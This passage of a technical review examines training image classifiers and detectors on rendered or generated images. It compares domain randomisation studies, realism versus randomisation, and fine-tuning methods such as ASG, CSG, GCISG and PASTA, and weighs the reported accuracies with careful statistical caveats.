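| ConvNeXt | 82 → 83 | 91 → 93 | 66 → 78 | 82 → 90 | 48 → 53 | 35 → 40 |
| Vision transformer | 67 → 77 | 82 → 89 | 62 → 77 | 69 → 75 | 32 → 44 | 31 → 40 |
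| DINO | 69 → 79 | 86 → 85 | 50 → 72 | 61 → 84 | 45 → 55 | 37 → 39 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 33 | 25 | 33 | 25 | 33 |

Randomisation raised accuracy in 28 of the 30 comparisons. In the other two, EfficientNet classified 50 of the 126 O-ring photographs correctly with or without randomisation, and DINO classified one fewer of the 92 fork photographs correctly with it. Zhu and colleagues write that they averaged three runs, but almost all of the accuracy figures in the appendix correspond to whole numbers of photographs, as a single run would produce. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance.

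The gains from randomisation depend heavily on the network. On the four parts at the picking station, ResNet trained on plain renderings recognised 32 of the 34 first gears but none of the second gears or pinions, so it apparently labelled most parts as first gears. Randomised renderings largely fixed this. ConvNeXt gained much less because it started higher, and on the cabin parts and the forks it did better with plain renderings than ResNet did with randomised ones. Better features from ImageNet may be a likelier reason for ConvNeXt's robustness than the attention mechanism Zhu and colleagues suggest, because ConvNeXt is purely convolutional. When a single network classified all 15 separate parts, ConvNeXt scored highest at 83%, followed by DINO at 78.4%, while guessing would have scored under 7%.

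Accuracy on some classes fell even where overall accuracy improved. ConvNeXt recognised 26 of 40 hooks when trained on plain renderings, but only 15 when trained on randomised ones. Its score on plugs, the class it most often confused with hooks, rose from 44 to 52 out of 53. EfficientNet recognised 14 fewer hooks and 38 more plugs. Randomisation seems partly to have moved the boundary between two classes that the networks could not separate well. Zhu and colleagues note that the hook is small, black and simple in shape, and usually sits on a black surface in the photographs. The networks may have responded to the darkness of the whole image. The researchers propose varying the colour, texture and material of the parts themselves, which neither version of the dataset does.

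### Classes that differ by a screw or a ring

The wheel task has four classes, because a worker can mount the wheel either way round and with or without its screw. A network that always recognised the side but guessed about the screw would score 50%, and most of the networks scored close to that. DINO, the best of them at 55%, recognised 30 of the 32 front views without a screw and none of the 32 with one. ConvNeXt also mostly confused wheels that differed only in the screw. An accuracy of twice the chance level is therefore misleading for an inspection system, because these networks had learned very little about detecting the screw.

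The O-ring results are worse. The three classes are a correctly fitted ring, a displaced one and a missing one. Random guessing on 126 photographs would score between about 25% and 42% in 95% of trials, so scores of 39% to 42% are hardly distinguishable from guessing. Each network also tended to give one answer more than the others. ConvNeXt recognised 40 of the 42 correct assemblies but only one of the 42 missing rings, while DINO recognised 41 missing rings and no correct assemblies.

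Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to the small size of the screw and the rings in the image, and to the larger, more easily recognised features of the wheel and the engine part around them. The kind of variation they used probably also contributed. Random backgrounds and tints teach a network to ignore what surrounds a part, which does not help when the distracting features belong to the part itself. The renderings also gave the screw the same colour and sheen every time, so a network could learn to detect it by a highlight that real screws do not show. Zhu and colleagues propose giving each component of an assembly its own random colour, so that the network can tell the components apart and learn how they fit together, but they had not yet tested this.

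Zhu and colleagues report accuracy only on photographs, so it is unclear whether the networks never learned the difference or learned it on renderings but could not apply it to photographs. A developer with the same problem can first check accuracy on held-out renderings. If that is also poor, larger or closer images of the screw are a better first remedy than more randomisation.

### Variety among the objects

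An experiment with cats and dogs separates several factors that SIP-17 combines. In *Domain randomization for neural network classification*, Valtchev and Wu (2021) rendered 10,000 images of each animal with the game engine Unity, using 10 cat models and 28 dog models of different breeds. For each image, the program chose a pose, a camera position, lights and a sky, and placed random shapes near the animal that could partly hide it. The program also covered the surroundings, but not the animal, with one of 74 materials. Valtchev and Wu kept the weights of a pre-trained VGG-16 network fixed, trained new final layers on its features, and tested the classifier on 5,000 photographs. Its accuracy was 85.3%, compared with about 97.5% for the same network trained on 20,000 photographs.

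The training was then repeated with one factor removed at a time. Using a single 3D cat model and a single 3D dog model lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points, far more than any other change. Removing the variety of skies or of surrounding materials made no significant difference, and variation in lighting also mattered little. Covering the animals themselves with random materials, such as wood, lowered accuracy slightly.

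Accuracy rose by 3 points, to 88.3%, when the animals stayed in their default upright pose instead of random ones, and it also rose without the shapes that partly hid them. Valtchev and Wu suspect that most of the test photographs show a whole animal standing still, so random poses and obstacles made the renderings less like the photographs.

Valtchev and Wu report results from the best of ten epochs (passes through the training images), as measured on the test photographs, and mention no repeat runs. This makes all the figures slightly optimistic and leaves the small differences uncertain. An effect of 16 points is much too large to explain this way. It also agrees with earlier work by Peng and colleagues, whose network, Valtchev and Wu note, was far more sensitive to the number of different objects per class than to the range of viewpoints.

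Two of their other conclusions are less convincing. Accuracy held steady when they added bicycles and then cars, but these are much easier to tell from cats than dogs are, so the result is weak support for their claim that synthetic training improves with more classes. On cartoon animals, the synthetic-trained network did nearly 20 points worse than the network trained on photographs, which weakens their claim that it generalises better to unfamiliar kinds of image. It scored higher only on average, and each network's average included the other's training domain, so the two averages came from different tests.

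### Textures, lights and distractors

Tobin and colleagues found that textures mattered a great deal when their network located objects on a table. With 10,000 training images, the network's error rose considerably when the images used fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. With 1,000 combinations, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000, so the additional arrangements of objects added almost nothing. Because textures and lighting changed together, some of the effect may come from the lighting.

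They also removed three other factors one at a time, using 20,000 training images in each case:

| Training images (average error in cm) | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

A network trained without distractor objects did almost as well as one trained with them when the target object was alone on the table, but its error quadrupled when other objects were present.

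Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) studied car detection in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*. Each synthetic image contained up to 14 cars, chosen from 36 models and covered with textures from about 8,000 photographs. It also had floating geometric shapes and other distractors, 1 to 12 lights, and a random background photograph. For the ablation, they trained a detector on 50,000 of these images, starting from ImageNet weights, and tested it on 500 photographs from the KITTI driving dataset.

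In Tremblay and colleagues' experiments, average precision was 73.7% with everything randomised. It fell to 67.6% when the light was fixed, and to 69.0% when the cars had no random textures. Using half as many textures gave 71.5%, and turning off augmentation (random crops, flips, noise and changes in brightness applied to finished images) gave 72.0%. Removing the distractors lowered average precision by only about one percentage point. The order of the smaller effects is unreliable, because they stopped training when performance on the test set levelled off and report no repeat runs.

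### Why the rankings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between Valtchev and Wu and the other two studies comes from differences in what each study varied. Tobin and colleagues had one exact shape per object, and Tremblay and colleagues used the same 36 cars throughout, so neither experiment could have found that variety among objects matters most. The difference in task explains this part of the disagreement well. A network learning "cat" has to find what many body shapes share, whereas "first gear" refers to a single CAD model, so a picking station has no comparable range of shapes to add. The closest equivalents are wear, dirt and small manufacturing differences, which CAD models usually leave out.

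The texture results are partly about different surfaces. In their main texture test, Valtchev and Wu changed the textures of the surroundings but not the animals' fur, while Tremblay and colleagues changed the textures of the cars. Real cars come in many colours, so random textures imitate them reasonably well, though they exaggerate the variation. Fur varies less and may help a classifier tell the animals apart, so replacing it with a wood texture could remove useful information.

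The task cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks also differed in how much they could learn from the renderings. Valtchev and Wu froze the features that VGG-16 had already learned, presumably from ImageNet photographs, in which lighting and backgrounds vary naturally. Tobin and colleagues and Tremblay and colleagues let training on the renderings change the features. A network whose features can change can also come to depend on a fixed lamp or a repeated texture, and randomisation prevents this. Repeating the cats-and-dogs ablation with all the weights trainable would show how much of the difference this explains.

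Whether distractors and obstacles help depends on the photographs. They were essential on Tobin's cluttered table, slightly useful on KITTI's roads and harmful for portraits of pets. A kind of variation seems to help when the photographs vary in that way and the network does not already ignore it. When the photographs do not vary in that way, the extra renderings at best use up training time. It is therefore worth watching the workers at the picking station for a few minutes to see whether their hands often cover part of a gear. If they do, the renderings should include partly hidden gears.

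### Training from scratch on varied renderings

A network trained only on renderings, from random weights, has learned nothing from photographs, so its accuracy reflects more directly what the renderings contribute. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, used Blender to render 12,000 images for each of ten VisDA-17 classes. They randomised the 3D model, the distance and direction of the camera, the position of a single lamp, the material and the background. They then trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on either these images or VisDA-17's own, less varied renderings, and tested it on the roughly 47,000 COCO photographs that VisDA-17 provides for the same classes.

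| Training images (accuracy on photographs, %) | No augmentation | Crops and flips | Stronger crops and colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-17 renderings | 22.0 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Randomised renderings, fixed set of 120,000 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 42.2 |
| Randomised renderings, never repeated | 25.0 | 27.5 | 42.8 |

Without augmentation, the more varied renderings added little more than a point to overall accuracy. Average accuracy across classes rose more, from 14.7% to 23.4%, so the network had become less dependent on a few common classes. With strong augmentation, the advantage in overall accuracy grew to 9 points. Random crops and colour changes are themselves a form of randomisation that takes little compute, and they evidently added variation that the renderings lacked. Ordinary crops and flips added less than a point when used with the fixed set of randomised renderings, so most of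 the gain from strong augmentation probably came from the colour changes or the more extreme changes of scale.

The result did not hold for every network. With strong augmentation, a vision transformer scored 31.8% with the randomised renderings and 31.5% with VisDA-17's. Tang and Jia used one random seed throughout, so the 0.3-point difference could be due to chance.

They also measured individual factors by fixing each in turn, but tested the results only on new renderings. Leaving out backgrounds lowered the score by 70 points, fixing the camera position by up to 63, using a single material by up to 37 and using a single distance by up to 19. Fixing the lamp position lowered it by about one point. The test images contained every variation that the training images lacked, so these losses show how strongly each factor changes a rendering, not how much it matters for photographs. Lighting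 ranked last on this test, whereas Tremblay and colleagues found it the most important of the factors they removed.

Tests on held-out renderings can miss such differences entirely. Araya-Martinez and colleagues trained industrial-parts detectors on two randomised datasets that differed in the materials of the parts. Each detector reached a mean average precision of 99.3% on held-out renderings made the same way as its training images, but on photographs one scored 95.1% and the other 92.5%. A developer choosing between two sets of ranges therefore needs at least a small set of labelled photographs for testing, even if none are used for training.

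Rendering more images does not make up for missing variation. Tang and Jia repeatedly doubled their training set until it held 12.8 million images. Accuracy on new renderings became nearly perfect, but accuracy on photographs almost stopped improving over the last few doublings. Detection studies with far smaller sets show the same pattern. In the manufacturing study by Zhu and others that introduced the SynMfg tool, going from 4,000 to 8,000 images raised mean average precision from 96.1% to 96.4% (cited in Araya-Martinez and colleagues). *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (Tao and Choi, 2026), a review of industrial vision, concludes from its own tests that the number of renderings alone does not close the gap, and that the design of the training distribution, the capacity of the detector and a small amount of real data can matter more.

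### Photorealism against randomisation

Even if variety matters more than quantity, the images may also have to look real. Eversberg and Lambrecht raised this question in the subtitle of their 2021 study of industrial object detection, "Realism versus domain randomization", which dealt with three types of turbine blade. Realism can mean accurately simulated light, objects with their true materials, or a scene that might actually occur, and an image can have any of these properties without the others.

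The comparisons below all concern detection. The first four use KITTI photographs to compare Tremblay and colleagues' randomised cars with Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset built to recreate KITTI's own scenes as closely as possible. The last three come from Araya-Martinez and colleagues and use photographs of their 32 industrial parts.

| Comparison | More faithful to the target (%) | More random (%) |
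|---|---|---|
| Cars, Faster R-CNN detector | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Cars, the same detector starting from COCO weights | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Cars, R-FCN detector | 64.6 | 71.5 |
| Cars, SSD detector | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| CAD parts, hand-matched or random materials | 92.5 | 95.1 |
| Scanned parts, scanned surfaces or random materials | 86.6 | 92.8 |
| CAD parts, reconstructed or random backgrounds | 92.1 | 92.5 |

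Randomisation does better in five of the seven comparisons, and the last is effectively a tie. The car results are weaker evidence than they look, because part of the advantage may come from quantity. Tremblay and colleagues used 100,000 randomised images against only 2,500 from Virtual KITTI, and found in a separate test that their own detector kept improving up to about 10,000 images. Quantity is arguably a legitimate advantage of crude images, which need no artists and render at 30 a second. With Faster R-CNN, the better-performing dataset also changed with the starting weights, which suggests that neither was clearly better for that detector.

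The industrial comparisons are better controlled because Araya-Martinez and colleagues changed one property at a time, used the same number of images and trained each detector six times. The gap between hand-matched and random materials was much wider than the variation between runs. Surfaces scanned from the real parts did worst, although they should have been the most faithful. The researchers attribute this to the scans recording shadows and highlights from the original lighting, to which the renderer then adds its own. Using random materials on the same scanned shapes added 6 points.

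These results do not favour unrealistic rendering in general. The random materials were physically based, so they reflected light as real metal or plastic would, and only the choice of material for each part was random. Random materials also achieved little on their own. When Araya-Martinez and colleagues removed one feature at a time from their best version, removing the physics simulation reduced performance the most. Rendering with the actual camera's focal length and image centre also helped. Both features make the scene more faithful to the target.

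Tremblay and colleagues also found signs that scenes need to be plausible. Their randomised detectors were more precise than those trained on Virtual KITTI over most of the range, but less precise when they had to find nearly every car. They suspect that the random scenes lacked ordinary context, such as rows of parked cars. Real images can supply that context. After further training on 6,000 of them, the randomised detector reached 98.5%, compared with 96.9% for the one first trained on Virtual KITTI and 96.4% for one trained on real images alone. Once real images had supplied the context, variety in the synthetic images apparently helped more than realism.

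A realistic simulator does not guarantee good transfer either. In *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, Hutter-Mironovova (2026) rendered seven kinds of fruit in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which can produce photorealistic images. She randomised the lighting, the camera position, and the number, pose and overlap of the fruit. Detectors trained on 1,000 or 5,000 of these images did worse on photographs than detectors trained on 50 or 100 real images. Training on both kinds of image gave results close to those from real images alone. She does not list the fruit's surface among the properties she randomised, and she names texture, lighting and surface properties among the visible differences that remained. Randomising the fruit's material might have helped, provided the detector could still distinguish red apples from green ones.

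The evidence on realism is more limited for classifiers. Valtchev and Wu's results with wooden dogs slightly favour realistic surfaces, but in SIP-17 classifiers still confused the hooks and gears even though every part had roughly its true colour.

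## Training methods that limit overfitting to renderings

Changing the training procedure, like improving the renderings, can raise accuracy on photographs. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has features that work on photographs. Training it further on renderings, known as fine-tuning, can destroy those features while accuracy on renderings keeps rising. Three methods from 2020 to 2022, ASG, CSG and GCISG, try to prevent this by comparing the network throughout training with a frozen copy of the original ImageNet network.

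### What fine-tuning on renderings destroys

In *Automated Synthetic-to-Real Generalization*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-101 on the VisDA-17 renderings to measure the harm from overfitting to them. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, then tested the network on the COCO photographs and checked how well it still classified ImageNet photographs.

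| Training on renderings | Accuracy on COCO photographs (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate in all layers | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Small learning rate, except in the final layer | 49.3 | 33.1 |
| Final layer only, the rest frozen | 53.3 | 77.4 |

With the large learning rate, the network lost almost everything it had learned from ImageNet. The most cautious option worked best, so training the rest of the network on about 150,000 labelled renderings did more harm than good.

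The usual remedy is to combine a small learning rate with early stopping. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on photographs was high in the first few epochs and then declined. The renderings alone are not enough to determine when to stop, as the VisDA-17 organisers had also found.

In *Contrastive Syn-to-Real Generalization*, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning an ImageNet network on renderings crowded its features together more than fine-tuning it on the same number of photographs. They scaled each image's feature vector to unit length and computed an "energy" from the logarithm of the inverse distance between each pair of vectors, which is higher when the vectors are closer together. The energy was 0.25 for the ImageNet network, 0.34 after fine-tuning on COCO photographs, and 0.44 after fine-tuning on renderings. Crowded features make it harder for a network to tell unfamiliar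 photographs apart.

A network can overfit to one set of renderings as well as to synthetic images in general. Tang and Jia trained a ResNet-50 on VisDA-17 renderings with strong augmentation, then tested it on their own randomised renderings. It scored 17.4%, barely above guessing, and did better on photographs.

### Keeping the outputs close to the ImageNet network

ASG, short for Automated Synthetic-to-real Generalization, passes every rendering through both the network in training and the frozen copy. The network in training has two output layers, a new one for the 12 classes and the original one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The loss is

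*L* = *L*task + λ *L*KL.

*L*task is the usual loss on the 12 labels. *L*KL measures how far the 1,000 ImageNet probabilities have drifted. For one rendering it is, apart from a constant,

Σ *p*c log( *p*c / *q*c ),

where *p*c is the probability the frozen network gives to ImageNet class *c*, and *q*c the probability from the network in training. Suppose the frozen network gives a rendered bus 70% for "minibus" and 30% for "trolleybus". If the network in training gives the same probabilities, the sum is zero. If it has drifted to 20% and 80%, the sum is 0.58. It does not matter whether "minibus" is correct, because the aim is only to keep the network's response to the image from changing too much. The method therefore needs the ImageNet weights but none of the ImageNet photographs.

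This extra loss raised accuracy on COCO from 28.2% to 58.7% with the large learning rate, and from 49.3% to 60.2% with the small one. Accuracy also no longer declined during training, so there was no need to choose when to stop. The weight λ had little effect, with accuracy between 58.5% and 60.1% for values from 0.01 to 1.

ASG also learns its learning rates. Chen and colleagues thought it would be too hard to choose a rate for each of about a hundred layers, so they divided ResNet-101 into seven groups of layers. At each step, a small recurrent network outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each group, which is multiplied by the base learning rate. The network is trained with REINFORCE, which is also used in VADRA to select renderings, and its reward is how much the combined loss has just fallen. Learning the rates raised accuracy from 60.2% to 61.1%. Because the gain is small and the procedure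 is complicated, someone using ASG could probably leave this part out.

Chen and colleagues then used the ASG network as the starting point for domain adaptation by self-training on unlabelled COCO photographs. In self-training, the network labels the photographs and then trains on its most confident labels as if they were correct. This raised accuracy from 61.1% to 84.6%, a gain that depends on having those photographs. The same procedure reached 77.9% when it started from an ordinary fine-tuned network, presumably because that network makes more mistakes in the first round of labels.

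### Keeping the features spread out

CSG compares features instead of output probabilities. Let *z* be the feature vector that the network in training produces for a rendering, and *z*⁺ the vector that the frozen network produces for the same rendering. The vectors *z*₁⁻ to *z*K⁻ come from the frozen network for *K* other renderings. The contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(*z*·*z*⁺/τ) / ( exp(*z*·*z*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*z*·*z*k⁻/τ) ) ],

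with τ = 0.07. It falls when *z* moves towards *z*⁺ and away from the other vectors. For example, if *z*·*z*⁺ is 0.9 and there is one other rendering with a similarity of 0.8, the loss is about 0.21. If that similarity is only 0.5, the loss is about 0.003. Most of the pressure therefore falls on renderings that the network can barely distinguish. These may belong to the same class, so two different buses also have to keep somewhat different features.

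CSG reached 64.05% on the COCO photographs, 3 points more than ASG, but the contrastive loss may not account for most of the gain. CSG also applies RandAugment, a set of random changes to the finished image. Without it, an early version scored 60.9%, about the same as ASG. RandAugment added 2 points, applying the loss to a second group of layers 0.9, and a pooling method that gives more weight to the important parts of the image 0.3.

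The evidence that diversity itself improves transfer is also indirect. Across the methods that Chen and colleagues compared, lower energy generally went with higher accuracy. But ASG, which has no diversity term, lowered the energy from 0.425 to 0.325, and CSG lowered it only slightly further, to 0.319. Staying close to the ImageNet network seems to preserve most of the diversity by itself.

In *Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2022) argue that matching every feature separately is too strict, because several neurons often respond to the same visual pattern, such as a dog's nose. Their method, CoCo, groups neurons that respond to the same images and compares the groups. Adding CoCo to CSG raised accuracy to 65.9%.

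### Guidance combined with invariance

*GCISG* (Nam, Choi and Lee, 2022) assumes that renderings and photographs share content, such as shape, but differ in style, such as texture, and that the label depends only on content. A network should therefore ignore style. The second assumption fails for parts that differ only in their surface.

GCISG adds two losses to the ordinary classification loss. The guidance loss is the squared distance between the features of the network being trained and those of the frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, after both are pooled and scaled to unit length. The invariance loss uses two randomly altered versions of the same rendering. It compares the features of each version with 65,536 feature vectors stored from earlier renderings, turns the similarities into probabilities, and penalises any difference between the two sets of probabilities.

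The invariance loss constrains the network more than domain randomisation does. A red gear and a blue gear must not only receive the same label, as in ordinary training, but also resemble the stored renderings in nearly the same way.

Accuracy on COCO was 55.9% with neither loss, 58.6% with invariance alone, 64.3% with guidance alone and 67.5% with both. Guidance accounted for most of the gain, and this simple distance matched the full CSG method without a contrastive loss.

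Nam and colleagues also compared how much ImageNet accuracy each method retained. Two methods that penalise changes to the weights had ImageNet accuracies of 49% and 54%, and scored 56% and 58% on COCO. CSG retained 73.8%, GCISG 75.4% and ASG 76.7%, and all three scored above 60% on COCO. The frozen network retained the full 77.4% but scored only 53.3% on COCO. Nam and colleagues conclude that retaining ImageNet accuracy helps up to a point, beyond which the network may retain knowledge too specific to ImageNet. A simpler explanation for the frozen network's low COCO score is that it could not adapt its features to the new classes. The methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much retention is best.

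### Changing the frequency content of a rendering

PASTA (Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2022) changes the training images rather than the loss. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared seven pairs of synthetic and real datasets, including VisDA-17, and found that in every pair the high-frequency amplitudes varied less in the synthetic images than in the photographs.

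PASTA multiplies each amplitude by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation

σ(*f*) = (α*f*)^*k* + β,

where *f* runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. It then reverses the transform to get an altered image. With the standard settings of α = 3, *k* = 2 and β = 0.25, σ is 0.34 at *f* = 0.1, 2.5 at *f* = 0.5 and 9.25 at *f* = 1. At high frequencies many of the multipliers are negative, which turns the light stripes of a wave dark and the dark ones light. The object usually remains recognisable because high-frequency amplitudes are small to begin with, but higher values of α and *k* can hide it.

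On VisDA-17, PASTA raised a ResNet-101's accuracy from 47.2% to 54.4% and a vision transformer's from 56.1% to 58.1%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested it with CSG, where accuracy averaged over three runs was 63.8% when they used RandAugment, 64.3% with PASTA and 65.9% with both. The standard deviation of the last result was 1.1 points, so the benefit of using both is uncertain.

The best evidence that high frequencies matter comes from another task, labelling every pixel of a driving scene. PASTA raised the score from 27.4% to 43.8%. Reversing the scheme to disturb low frequencies the most lowered the score to 8.9%.

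A developer can apply PASTA or RandAugment to any stored rendering with very little work and without the 3D models. Changing the scene before rendering takes more work, but the renderer then calculates how the change affects the image. A rougher surface on a gear, for instance, blurs the highlights in a way that depends on the lamps and the shape of the teeth. PASTA can only strengthen or weaken the detail an image already has, and an image of a smooth grey gear has very little. The two approaches can reinforce each other, as randomised scenes and strong augmentation did in Tang and Jia's experiments with a ResNet-50.

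### Comparing the results

Every network below was trained on renderings and tested on the COCO photographs of VisDA-17. The fourth column shows whether training also used photographs from the target domain.

| Method | Backbone | Starting weights | Target photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ten classes (Tang and Jia) | ResNet-50 | Random | None | 33.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 47.2–55.9 |
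| Final layer only | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 53.3 |
| PASTA | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 54.4 |
| ASG | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 61.1 |
| CSG | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 64.1 |
| CSG with CoCo | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 65.9 |
| CSG with PASTA | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 65.9 |
| GCISG | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | None | 67.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | None | 56.1 |
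| PASTA | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | None | 58.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | ViT-B/16 | DINO (ImageNet without labels) | None | 60.9 |
| PASTA | ViT-B/16 | DINO (ImageNet without labels) | None | 63.6 |
| ASG, then self-training | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | Unlabelled | 82.5–84.6 |
| GCISG, then self-training | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | Unlabelled | 83.6 |

Small differences in this table mean little because the baselines varied between experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same ResNet-101 gave 47.2% in the PASTA experiments, 49.3% in those for ASG and CSG, and 55.9% in those for GCISG, where the baseline already included RandAugment. This range of nearly 9 points is wider than the gap between ASG and GCISG.

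The scores are probably also somewhat too high. The ASG, CSG and GCISG papers chose settings such as λ, the strength of augmentation and the layers to compare by testing on the COCO photographs, then reported accuracy on the same photographs. The VisDA-17 organisers had provided the YouTube frames as a second target to avoid this. Choosing settings this way can't explain gains as large as those from guidance, which also held over a wide range of λ.

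GCISG's lead over ASG shrinks from more than 6 points to about one when unlabelled target photographs are available. With the same version of self-training, the GCISG network reached 83.6% and the ASG network 82.5%.

### The photographs behind the starting weights

The main objection to these results is that the classifiers were pretrained on real photographs. ImageNet contains 1.28 million of them, more than eight times the number of VisDA-17 renderings, and its classes include airliners, school buses and mountain bikes. Chen and colleagues' description of ASG as working "without seeing and training on real data" is true only of the fine-tuning. ASG, CSG and GCISG rely on photographs more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because they use the ImageNet network to guide every training step.

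The objection matters little in practice to a manufacturer, because the ImageNet weights are free to download and nobody has to photograph or label a gear. It matters more for the claim that renderings can replace photographs, which none of the ImageNet-based results can support. It could also matter for X-rays or thermal images, where features learned from everyday photographs may be less useful.

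Training from random weights worked well for Tobin and colleagues in locating simple shapes, but it works much worse for classification. Tang and Jia's best network scored 96.3% on new renderings but only 42.8% on photographs. Making the networks larger gave diminishing improvements.

Tang and Jia also report that domain adaptation fails without pre-training. In their study, networks pre-trained on synthetic images adapted better than those pre-trained on real ones, which could remove the need for ImageNet in domain adaptation.

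### Larger pre-trained models

The table suggests that the starting weights can matter as much as the training method. DINO was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and ordinary fine-tuning from its weights gave 60.9%, almost the same as ASG. More recent models learn from far larger collections. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabelled images, while CLIP learns to match images with their captions.

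CLIP can classify a photograph without any training on the task, by comparing the photograph's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a bus". A survey, *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), gives CLIP's accuracy on VisDA-17 as 84.4% with a ResNet-101 and 88.9% with a ViT-B/16, presumably on the same COCO photographs. Even the lower figure is 17 points above GCISG's, although CLIP did not train on the renderings. Two methods that adapt CLIP with unlabelled target photographs scored 80.8% and 87.7% with a ResNet-101, so adapting it did not always help.

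For everyday objects, a good pre-trained model now matters more than the choice between ASG, CSG and GCISG. Researchers still use the older setup. *VT-DUDA* (2026), for example, tests a new adaptation method on VisDA-17 with a ResNet-101. This makes new methods easy to compare with old ones, but a gain with ResNet-101 may not carry over to stronger models.

Better starting weights matter less once unlabelled target photographs are available. *ExPLoRA* (2024) reports that SSRT, an adaptation method for vision transformers, reached an average accuracy of about 88.8% starting from weights trained on a larger version of ImageNet and 89.9% starting from DINOv2 weights. The average rose to 90.9% when DINOv2 was first trained further, without labels, on the renderings and photographs. With the DINOv2 weights, accuracy on one of the 12 classes was still 48%.

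Specialised training also seems to add little to strong features. Liu and colleagues compared a simple classifier trained on frozen CLIP features with CondCAD, a contrastive method, on four benchmarks that include photographs, paintings and sketches. With one CLIP model, the simple classifier averaged 59.6% and CondCAD 59.1%; with another, they averaged 65.1% and 65.6%. Adding CoCo to CondCAD raised its averages to 60.4% and 66.4%. None of these benchmarks tests transfer from renderings to photographs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

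*Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained a classifier on synthetic images alone to detect signs of poor health in wild animals, such as hair loss. The researchers froze DINOv2 and trained a small network on its features, using 553 synthetic images made from camera-trap pictures. On real camera-trap photographs, accuracy averaged 81.1% over the two classes, healthy and suspect. The classifier ranked a suspect animal above a healthy one 85% of the time, about as often as on held-out synthetic images (83%). These results are encouraging, but the synthetic images started out as real ones, which makes the task easier than working from renderings. The experiment also did not compare freezing with fine-tuning.

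Frozen features do not remove the difference between synthetic and real images. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), a classifier given only DINOv2 features could still tell generated images from photographs, including images from generators it was not trained on. This difference does not necessarily cause errors, because it may have little to do with the features that separate one class from another. Still, a good score on renderings does not guarantee a good score on real images, even with a very large model.

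Industrial parts are a harder test, because web captions are unlikely to describe how a truck maker's first gear differs from its second. In SIP-17, the frozen DINO network scored lower overall than the fully fine-tuned ConvNeXt, but the two started from different weights, so the result does not show whether freezing helped or hurt. A fairer test would compare a frozen network, ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with a guidance loss, all starting from the same DINOv3 or CLIP weights. A manufacturer could run that comparison in a few days with a few dozen parts and a small set of labelled photographs.

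## Training on images from generative models

Large pre-trained models can supply training images as well as starting weights. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, so a developer can make labelled images of dogs without a 3D model of a dog. The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024, when the generators were weaker than today's.

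### From a class name to a labelled image

The program puts a class name, such as "tabby cat", into a prompt, and a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. Guided by these numbers, the generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, usually for 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The program stores the picture with "tabby cat" as its label, and can make a different picture from the same prompt by starting from new noise.

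A renderer computes an image *g(y, θ)* from the class and the scene parameters. A generator computes *G(p(y), z, s)*, where *p(y)* is the prompt for class *y*, *z* is the noise and *s* is the guidance scale. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, as ε₁ with the prompt and as ε₀ without it, and combines the two:

ε = ε₀ + *s*(ε₁ − ε₀).

If the model predicts 0.10 for one value without the prompt and 0.14 with it, a guidance scale of 2 doubles the difference and gives 0.18, while Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 gives 0.40. Strong guidance makes the images match the prompt more closely but also makes them look more alike.

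The prompt wording, the noise and the guidance scale control the image as θ does in rendering, but much less precisely. A renderer can tilt the camera by 0.07 radians, whereas a prompt can only include a phrase such as "low angle". The generator uses patterns in its training images to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and these patterns can differ by class. If it usually puts cats on sofas and dogs on lawns, a classifier can learn to distinguish them by the background. A renderer prevents this by sampling the background independently of the label.

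The label is also less certain, because a generator may draw something other than the class in the prompt.

### Prompts, backgrounds and guidance

In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz et al. (2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make a synthetic copy of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 126,689 photographs. They generated as many images for each class as the original has, trained a ResNet-50 on them from random weights, and tested it on real ImageNet photographs.

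Using only class names as prompts caused several problems. The prompt "papillon" produced butterflies, although the ImageNet class is a breed of dog. "Pirate ship" often produced illustrations, and most images showed one object in the middle of the frame. The researchers therefore added either the broader category from the WordNet dictionary ("toy spaniel") or the dictionary definition. In another version, they joined the broader category to one of 365 places with the word "inside". They also lowered the guidance scale.

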